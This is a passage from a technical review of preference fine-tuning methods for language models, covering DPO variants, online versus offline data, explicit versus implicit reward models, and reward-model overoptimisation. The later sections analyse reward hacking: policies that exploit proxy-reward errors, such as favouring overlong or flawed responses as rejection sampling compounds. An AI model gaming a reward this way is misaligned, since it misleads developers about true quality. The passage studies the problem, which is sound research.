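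*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL divergence is too weak a penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats, although the data contain almost no evidence about that response. The paper's method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. This takes a one-line code change, replacing DPO's $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the added penalty, the limit is roughly 11 times.

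An example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows what this buys. A prompt has a safe answer with a reward of 0.5, two rare answers and a useless one with a reward of 0. One of the rare answers has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but only labels can reveal which. Ten pairs contain neither rare answer 12% of the time, and the learner then has to guess. Suppose it guesses wrong:

| | Safe answer | Bad rare answer | Good rare answer | Useless answer | True average reward |
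|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO puts nearly all its probability on an answer that nobody has judged. It also lowers the probability of the safe answer, the best one in the dataset, so wrong extrapolation is another way preferred responses can become less likely. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 brings DPO up to 0.33, so careful tuning nearly closes the gap in this small case. Huang and colleagues show that the difference grows with more data. Even with the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO approaches the safe answer's reward exponentially more slowly than χPO.

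An older repair adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss to keep good responses likely. Evidence on it conflicts. Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusal rates more. Huang and colleagues prove that it does not prevent overoptimisation in general. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with the other repairs on Llama 3.2 3B:

| Method | Dialogue win rate, judged by a reward model | Dialogue win rate, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
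|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance sampling | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The first two columns compare responses with the preferred ones in Anthropic's dialogue data. The last two are general tests of instruction-following, and the models tested on them were trained on a different dataset. Importance sampling gained about 3 points over DPO on dialogue, well beyond the variation between three random seeds. χPO did best on AlpacaEval and worst on MT-Bench, so its theoretical advantage did not carry over consistently. One dialogue judge ranked the length penalty second and the other ranked it last, so gains this small could easily depend on the judge.

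EXPO, a method from Hu and colleagues, drops the implicit reward and explicitly penalises departures from the reference policy. It can preserve good behaviour while improving the rest. They report that it achieves higher win rates than DPO and its variants on real preference data.

None of these losses adds information about responses that people haven't compared. An importance weight applies only to responses in the dataset. The guarantee for χPO covers only policies whose typical responses the reference policy already produces reasonably often. In the example above, χPO avoids disaster but can't find the good rare answer. The best $\beta$ for χPO also depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

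Even so, other methods can get more from fixed pairs than ordinary DPO does. Zhang and colleagues first train a separate preference model on the pairs, then train the policy to match that model's predicted probabilities instead of the raw labels. This method performs about as well as iterative DPO and takes about 42% less training time.

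## Why do fresh responses help when the preference labels are the same?

Several groups have found that they get a better policy from a fixed set of preference pairs if they train a reward model on the pairs and then train the policy on fresh responses scored by that model, rather than training the policy on the pairs directly. This is odd, because the reward model learned everything it encodes about people's preferences from those same pairs, and the fresh responses contain no human judgement. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that passing the pairs through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

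*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and every stage of training reaches its optimum. This holds however few pairs there are and whatever responses they contain. Since the two methods differ in practice, at least one assumption must fail. The inequality also limits only how much information the data hold and does not determine how much of it a given training procedure uses.

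### The same loss on fixed and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most thorough comparison. They used an 11B gold model to relabel four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge chatbots against each other. In the offline runs, they trained a 770M policy on these pairs. In the online runs, they first used the pairs to train a preference model of the same size, which takes two responses as input and predicts which is better. This model then labelled two fresh responses from the current policy to each prompt. Both kinds of run used the IPO loss.

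The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy. On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as divergence increased in both online and offline runs, but the online runs were generally better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets. If anything, the comparison favoured the offline runs, because their results pool several learning rates, penalties and run lengths of up to 20,000 steps, while the online runs used one setting and 4,000 steps.

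To test whether online runs win simply because they cover more responses, the researchers saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from numerical noise. When the same pairs were shuffled into random order, most of the gap between offline and online training remained. On Chatbot Arena, though, the policy trained on shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the very latest policy.

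To test whether the offline responses were simply too poor, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, had the gold model label them, and trained the SFT policy on these pairs. The SFT policy barely improved and ended up far worse than the policy that wrote the responses, even though the responses were good and the labels were perfect. The theory behind DPO and IPO predicts that the trained policy will improve on the policy that wrote the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that this prediction fails here because the theory assumes the data cover every possible response.

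Fresh responses probably help because they are answers the policy currently gives, so training on them changes its behaviour more. Suppose a policy gives ordinary answers 98% of the time and two better answers, B and C, 1% of the time each. Training on a pair that prefers C to B might raise the odds of C over B ninefold. C then rises to 1.8% and B falls to 0.2%, but 98% of answers are still ordinary, so the policy has hardly changed even though the loss has fallen. The same ninefold change on a pair that prefers C to an ordinary answer raises C to 8.3%. Most fresh pairs are of this more useful kind, and their answers improve as the policy does. Shuffling the pairs puts comparisons between excellent answers at the start of training, when the policy rarely gives either one.

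Two further datasets fit this account. Pairing a response from the SFT policy with one from the online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing responses from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps, though both datasets contrast a weaker response with a stronger one. The original pairs were also hard to improve on, because the SFT policy had trained on their responses and they were already close to what it would generate.

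The preference model classified the training pairs more accurately than the policies did, at about 70–90% against a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. It also stayed ahead of the policies on responses generated during an online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original pairs. Among offline runs, however, a policy's accuracy had almost no correlation with its win rate. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones but ranked less than 50% of the original pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the offline policies. Ranking old responses is a different skill from writing good new ones, and the online loss trains the policy to rank only the responses it is writing at the time.

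The effect of data order also depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using supervised fine-tuning on the better response of each pair. Online training still did better on most datasets, but shuffled online data did about as well as live data. So coverage accounts for the gap under this loss, and order matters mainly for a loss based on the difference between the two responses. In the example, fine-tuning on C makes C more likely whether or not the other answer in the pair was common. With policies of 3B and 11B parameters, shuffled data came closer to live data on two of three tasks, while the gap between offline and online training shrank more slowly. These are still small models, and order may matter less in large ones.

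### Reaching responses that the starting policy rarely gives

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) conclude that whether sampling from the current policy is worthwhile depends on how far the best responses are from the ones the policy already gives.

Researchers built tasks in which the true reward is a known function of length. In one, shorter responses are always better, so the best responses are very different from the SFT policy's. In another, the best length is the dataset's average of 203, which the SFT policy already tends to produce. For both tasks, they trained a reward model on preference pairs. They then varied how many responses the policy generated before training on them, keeping each gradient step the same size. With large batches, much of the training uses responses from an outdated policy. On the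 first task, PPO learned faster and reached shorter responses with small, frequent batches. On the second, batch size made almost no difference.

Suppose a policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50. About one response in 740 will have a length of 50 or less. Once training has moved the mean to 150, about one in 44 will, and at a mean of 100, about one in 6. A fixed dataset drawn from the first policy would contain very few of these short responses however long training continued, whereas a policy that keeps sampling produces more of them as its mean length falls.

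The researchers made the first task harder by cutting short 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the SFT policy's output. Frequent sampling then helped even more. Frequent sampling also gave higher gold rewards in a realistic test with a 1.4B model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. Using each sample more than once was often fine. PPO, which discounts responses that have become too unlikely, did as well with eight updates per sample as with one. For fine-tuning on the best of several samples, two updates worked better than one, but many more made results worse. DPO on fresh pairs beat both offline DPO and PPO on the two tasks where the best responses were far from the SFT policy's output.

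However, these length tasks favour on-policy sampling. A rule like "shorter is better" holds far outside the training pairs, so the reward model's scores are unlikely to misdirect the policy as its responses come to differ more from those pairs.

### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap with theory. They say that the data *cover* a policy if, for some constant $C$,

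$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

when the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. *Global coverage* requires this of every possible policy, including one that always gives the same rare response. That is only possible if the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $1/C$. *Local coverage* requires it only of policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the best policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage.

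RLHF and DPO differ in how they keep the policy close to the reference model. RLHF samples responses from the current policy, so it can estimate the KL divergence from the reference and penalise it. DPO evaluates only the responses in the dataset, and the previous section showed that its loss can stay low while the policy shifts probability to other responses. If the dataset covers only some of the possible responses, the DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference can even be infinite.

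The theorem for RLHF still has to assume local coverage, meaning that the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one stays reasonably small. A modest KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because a rare response can still become thousands of times as likely as it was.

Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), tests the idea directly. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and also samples fresh responses, which it uses only to estimate and penalise the KL divergence from the reference policy. Even though nobody labels these responses and no reward model scores them, HyPO beat DPO on Reddit summaries, with a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4 and a smaller divergence. It also did better on general chat benchmarks.

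Swamy and colleagues, several of whom also wrote that paper, doubt that this is the whole explanation. They note that adding a KL penalty to DPO has not fully closed the gap to online training, that some successful methods have no explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, and that the gap appears in their own experiments even when the online and offline runs use the same regulariser. The last objection is weaker than it looks, because the same regulariser can have different effects on different data. As the previous section explained, part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty when the responses come from the current policy, but stops doing so as the policy moves away from the one that generated them.

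### Is a judge easier to learn than a writer?

Swamy and colleagues propose instead that fresh responses help because, for many tasks, recognising a good response is simpler than writing one. They kept the two arms of their experiment as similar as they could. Both trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings. For the online arm, they added a linear layer to the SFT model, trained it as a reward model on the same pairs, and used it to rank 25 fresh responses per prompt. They then used the top and bottom responses as the new pair. After the same number of gradient steps, the online arm's win rate was 10–12 points higher, and the gap was about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training after DPO also helped more than a second epoch of DPO.

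They then tested other explanations. If extra samples, though redundant, helped by making the optimisation problem easier, more of them should help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies do from diverse data, they replaced the dataset with pairs sampled only from the SFT policy and labelled by GPT-4o. Online training still improved the DPO policy, which is evidence against that explanation. However, online training from the SFT policy now only matched offline DPO, as the on-policy account would predict, because the fixed pairs already came from the starting policy.

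Their own hypothesis needs a distinction between scoring a complete response and choosing its next word. Suppose responses have two words. If the first is "a", the two possible endings have rewards of 0 and 2, and if it is "b", both endings have a reward of 1. A reward model has to score only the four finished responses. A policy also has to choose the first word, and the value of that choice depends on every possible ending:

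$$Q(\text{word}) = \log \sum_{\text{endings}} \exp(r)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that treats all four responses as equally likely, this gives 2.13 for "a" and 1.69 for "b", so the optimal policy begins with "a" 61% of the time. In a long response, choosing each word requires the same kind of calculation over a vast number of possible endings. DPO has to learn the results of these calculations from the preference pairs alone, while RLHF learns the simpler reward function from the pairs and then uses sampling to work out the policy that follows from it. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, so it needs less data.

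If this is right, online training should have no advantage when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where a round of online training improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 point. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a human-written summary reappears, in order, in the model's summary. To compute this score, a model would have to know the human summary, which it could then simply copy. Online training gave no improvement here. They also found that a much smaller reward model picked the best of $n$ summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

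Neither test rules out the other accounts. If coverage caused the gap, the gap would also be smaller for two-word summaries, because a dataset can cover them far more easily than long ones. On a new prompt, a reward model has no access to the human summary, so online training under ROUGE-L may have failed because its reward model was poor.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, refute one version of the argument, that a DPO policy scores responses badly because it must also learn to generate them. An *explicit* reward model computes its score from its hidden representation of the whole response. An *implicit* reward model is a DPO policy whose implicit reward is used as the score. Both can start from the same language model and be trained on the same data with the same loss.

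Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if training raises its chance of generating a correct answer by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the original model generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model might generate one once in 45 million attempts and still rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

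They confirmed this on a task where correct answers are easy to check but hard to find. Each prompt describes a graph, and a correct response is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B. On new graphs, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. But the implicit model never generated a correct cycle, even for graphs it had trained on. So a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write correct ones, which counts against DPO as a way of training models to write.

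Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular words. Raising an explicit model's reward for one response tends to raise its reward for others with similar hidden representations. An implicit model's reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, so the same update may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. The researchers trained both kinds on the general instruction dataset UltraFeedback, using six models of 1B to 8B parameters. Explicit models were usually more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on pairs with paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. Fresh responses to familiar prompts mostly change the wording rather than the subject, and explicit models usually handle that kind of change better.

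Zhang and colleagues linked this difference to the quality of the trained policy. They labelled single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's data with a gold model based on Mistral-7B. The explicit model, the offline DPO policy and the iterative DPO policy all started from the same Pythia SFT checkpoint. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. The explicit model predicted the gold model's preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO policy did, and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 fresh responses.

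To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on random labels for three epochs. The implicit model memorised nearly all of the labels, while the explicit one stayed close to chance accuracy. They attribute this to the size of the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit 1.4B model and 103 million in the implicit one. However, three epochs at one learning rate test how readily a model memorises, and the explicit model might also memorise the labels in a longer run.

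The previous section mentioned their method of training a policy on an explicit model's predicted probabilities, without any fresh responses. They call it DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation). For each pair, the explicit model gives a probability $\hat p$ that the labelled winner really is the better response. DP3O mixes $\hat p$ with the original label and trains the policy to match the result:

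$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,t \log p_\theta + (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\,\big], \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $p_\theta = \sigma(m)$ is the preference probability implied by the policy's margin $m$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85 and rises if the margin grows larger, so training no longer treats a single label as certain. If $\hat p$ is 0.3, the explicit model favours the response labelled as worse, and the target margin is −0.85.

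For the 2.8B model, Zhang and colleagues averaged the win rates against the SFT policy and against the preferred responses in the dataset. DPO scored 63.3%, DP3O 68.0% and iterative DPO 72.7%. DP3O therefore closed only half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO on this measure, though the researchers call DP3O and iterative DPO comparable. Training took 0.92 hours for DPO, 1.55 for DP3O and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Softening every label by the same amount made DPO worse, so DP3O's gain comes from the explicit model's estimates for individual pairs.

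### When fresh responses do not help

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that fixed data work better for some models. They trained each model with DPO either on UltraFeedback's existing responses or on fresh ones from the model itself. PairRM, a public preference model, labelled both sets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following.

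| Training data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 always gained more from fresh responses. Zephyr, which started much weaker, gained more than twice as much from fixed data as from fresh data in the first round, but four times as much from fresh data after that. Phi-2 did slightly better on fixed data throughout, though changes of a point or so at such low win rates may be noise. The pattern was similar for two other weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B.

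Sun and colleagues divide training into an early stage, when a model needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and a later stage, when it needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses sampled from Llama 3, which are better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. The Llama 3 responses added 5.4 points to the untrained Zephyr, while UltraFeedback's added 12.7. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 responses added 8.6 points and UltraFeedback's added 3.0. Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 at this stage, so quality alone doesn't explain the later advantage of fresh data.

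They also suggest a simple rule for choosing between fresh and fixed data, which is to have the preference model compare the policy's responses with those in the dataset and train on whichever set wins more often. This rule picked the better data in most cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh responses, when it favoured fresh data even though fixed data gave the larger gain.

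These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues because the fixed data are so different. UltraFeedback contains responses from several other models, some much stronger than Zephyr or Phi-2, so it can include answers that a weak policy would almost never sample. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the SFT policy had already trained on the dataset's responses.

Fresh responses can also fail because the labels are bad. Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the preference labels before any training and measured the same average win rate.

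| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the preference labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat DPO but fell behind DP3O. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO's responses beat those of the untrained SFT policy only 17% of the time. Iterative DPO turns the explicit model's scores into definite winners and losers and trains the next round on them, so errors can accumulate. DP3O keeps the probabilities, which stay close to 50% when the model doesn't clearly favour either response.

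### Which explanations can hold together?

An explicit reward model can judge new wordings better than a DPO policy can, and fresh responses can direct its judgements to answers that the policy actually gives. Zhang and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with an implicit reward model as the judge, so their results for the 2.8B model make it possible to separate these two effects.

| | Without an explicit reward model | With an explicit reward model |
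|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| Fresh responses | 66.8% (iterative DPO, implicit judge) | 72.7% (iterative DPO, explicit judge) |

The explicit model adds 4.7 points with fixed responses and 5.9 with fresh ones. Fresh responses add 3.5 points without the explicit model and 4.7 with it. The two contributions are similar in size, and the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains, at least in this one small setting. The comparison is imperfect because DP3O uses probabilities and iterative DPO uses definite labels. The iterative version reached 74.3% when it also used probabilities.

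Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment isolates the effect of matching each pair to the policy at that point in training, which this table can't do. Both of their runs used the same responses and the same labels from the same explicit model, so neither better judging nor wider coverage can explain the remaining difference. HyPO similarly isolates the KL penalty by adding fresh responses without any judge.

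Swamy and colleagues and Razin and colleagues explain the explicit model's better judgement differently, so their accounts are harder to combine. If a DPO policy judged poorly because writing is hard, it should have judged worst on Hamiltonian cycles, where writing is hardest, but it slightly outperformed the explicit model there. A narrower form of the hypothesis is still possible, in which the difficulty of writing doesn't harm a policy's judgement but keeps a policy that judges well from writing well. The low classification accuracy of Tang and colleagues' best-writing policies fits that version, as does the Hamiltonian model that could recognise a cycle but never produced one.

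## Why does repeated rejection sampling overfit a frozen reward model?

Fresh responses help only as long as the reward model ranks them correctly. Each round of rejection sampling trains the policy on its highest-scoring responses, and the next round samples from the trained policy. Because each round builds on the earlier selections, a few modest rounds can add up to a very strict selection. If the reward model stays frozen, responses that it scores too highly keep gaining probability, and no new human judgement corrects the error.

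### The algorithm

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), describe the basic version. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy generates $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores them, and the developers keep only the best response to each prompt.
3. They fine-tune the current policy on those responses, as if people had written them.

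Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue prompts this way, with 2,048 prompts a round and $K$ set to 8, 16 or 32. They stopped when the average reward levelled off, after 10–12 rounds for the two larger values. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, ran the recipe for ten rounds on a 3B model with 32 responses per prompt. Each round therefore scores 65,536 responses and trains on 2,048 of them. They report that sampling from the latest policy is far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the first one. (Meta used a similar method for Llama 2, but kept retraining its reward models.)

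*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre et al., 2023) uses each batch of samples several times because sampling takes a lot of compute. The policy first generates a large dataset, which the developers add to the original training data. They then fine-tune the policy on the combined data repeatedly, raising the minimum score for inclusion each time, before generating a new dataset. On machine translation, ReST improved both automated quality scores and human ratings.

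### How selection compounds

On the first section's ranking scale from 0 to 1, a sample from the original policy falls below position $u$ with probability $u$. The best of $n$ samples falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Now suppose fine-tuning reproduces this distribution exactly. In the second round, each sample falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, and the best of $n$ does so with probability $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. After $k$ rounds,

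$$\Pr(\text{position} \le u) = u^{\,n^k}$$

which is the distribution for the best of $n^k$ samples from the original policy. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore match best-of-64. By the formula in the first section they cost 3.17 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.64 for a single round, and they use only 12 samples per prompt. Eight rounds match best-of-65,536 and cost about 10 nats with 32 samples per prompt. After the first few rounds, each new one adds about $\log n$ nats.

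ReST's filtering also compounds when each new dataset is sampled from the improved policy. Keeping the top tenth of a policy's responses gives a distribution with a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, from that policy. Raising the threshold on the same samples only makes that selection stricter. If the improved policy generates a new dataset and ReST keeps the top tenth again, what remains is the top hundredth of the original distribution, at 4.6 nats.

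Iterative DPO also compounds if developers reset the reference policy to the latest policy after each round, because $k$ rounds against one reward function divide the effective $\beta$ by $k$, as explained earlier. If rewards under the original policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the average reward rises by $ks^2/\beta$ and the KL divergence from the original policy is $k^2 s^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $s = \beta = 1$, the divergence is 0.5 nats after one round, 2 after two and 4.5 after three. If developers instead keep the original policy as the reference, every round has the same optimum and extra rounds only bring the policy closer to it.

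Real training raises reward much more slowly than these formulas predict. In the RAFT experiments, the SFT policy's responses had an average reward of 0.77, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. One perfect round would have raised the policy's average to 3.43, but it reached only 2.29 after all the rounds. Fine-tuning on one good response to each of 2,048 prompts probably teaches the policy general habits more than it teaches the best answer to a new prompt. The formulas therefore give an upper limit on how quickly selection accumulates. They still show why a small $n$ does not prevent overfitting if the rounds continue.

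### Which errors make true quality fall

Selection on a noisy score does not have to do harm. Gao and colleagues analyse a proxy reward that is the sum of true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$. If both are normal with a mean of zero, a response with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

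When the reward model's errors vary as much as quality does, half of any gain in the proxy reward is a gain in quality. If both have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-4 raises the proxy by about 1.5 and quality by 0.7, while best-of-64 raises them by 3.3 and 1.7. Quality never falls, however strict the selection, but it rises less than the proxy does, a shortfall known as *regressional Goodhart*.

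True quality falls only if the reward model makes a different kind of error. Suppose that, in the same example, one response in a thousand has a flaw. The reward model scores these flawed responses above all others, although their true quality is 3 standard deviations below average. This is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error, which is rare but much larger than a normal distribution would allow. Ideal rounds of best-of-4 give the following results:

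| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | KL from original (nats) | Share of flawed responses | Average quality without the flaw | Average quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 3.17 | 6% | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 4.55 | 23% | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 64% | 2.30 | −1.10 |

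The proxy reward rises in every round. A developer who inspected a hundred responses after the second round would expect one or two to be flawed, but after the fifth round most responses are flawed.

Ordinary reward-model training can produce errors like this. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, a reward model trained to the minimum of its loss rates the third response infinitely higher than the first, just as DPO treats a single label as certain. The policy then learns from one mistaken label to give a response whose true reward is 0. Real networks don't reach this extreme, but they too are least reliable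 on responses that the data rarely cover.

Errors can also grow as the policy moves away from the training data, which Gao and colleagues call *extremal Goodhart*. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection will then favour answers that are too long. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. They expect such errors to be the main reason for the declines they measured. The falling accuracy of the preference model in Tang and colleagues' online runs fits this explanation.

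### The measured curves

For reinforcement learning with PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula given earlier for DPO, $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, a different formula fitted better:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, so a policy has lost its whole gain once its KL divergence is four times that at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results of a later run with $n$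 up to 60,000.

Repeated rejection sampling lies somewhere between best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. If every round reproduced its target exactly, it would follow the best-of-$n$ curve, because $k$ rounds would produce the same distribution as best-of-$n^k$. In practice, fine-tuning also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, as reinforcement learning does. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the KL divergence that is safe for one method is little guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy reward, although PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

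Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. For PPO, $a$ stayed the same as reward models grew, and only $b$, which controls the decline, got smaller. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6B policy started with better responses and gained less than the 1.2B policy, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

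Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can then do no better than pick the best of the $2M$, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal values grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. If a fraction $p$ of the responses are relevant to a given prompt and the KL divergence is at most $D$, the gain in true quality is at most

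$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. An ideal round of best-of-$n$ uses about $\log n$ nats, so one more round of best-of-4 requires four times as many comparisons, and one more round of best-of-32 requires 32 times as many. Going beyond the budget brings no further gain in this model, but whether it causes a decline depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

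To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 4B policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. With error-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm did almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy), but a straight line in $M$ explained only 57% for that proxy, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The growth was also slow when simulated noise made a third of the labels wrong, and when the researchers reweighted the responses exponentially, as ideal RLHF would, instead of picking the best one. They didn't train any policies on the selected responses, so the study is better evidence of the reward model's limits than of how fast training reaches them.

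Once true quality under best-of-$n$ has peaked, it keeps falling as $n$ grows, provided that quality changes direction only once as the reward model's score increases. This condition is plausible when one kind of error dominates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) omits the condition and states a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or turns exactly once. That is too general. Suppose quality is high in the top tenth of scores, low in the top thousandth and high again in the top millionth. Average quality would then rise, fall and rise again as $n$ increases.

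None of this proves that every long run of rejection sampling overfits the reward model. Seven people compared responses from two RAFT policies on 100 prompts, without knowing which policy wrote which response. They preferred the $K = 32$ policy's response on 40 prompts and the $K = 8$ policy's on 24, and called the other 36 ties. The $K = 32$ policy also had the higher reward, 2.29 against 2.14, so the human preferences still matched the reward model's ranking. Dong and colleagues stopped training when the reward levelled off, and their policies may never have passed the point where response quality peaks.

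### Overfitting to prompts and losing variety

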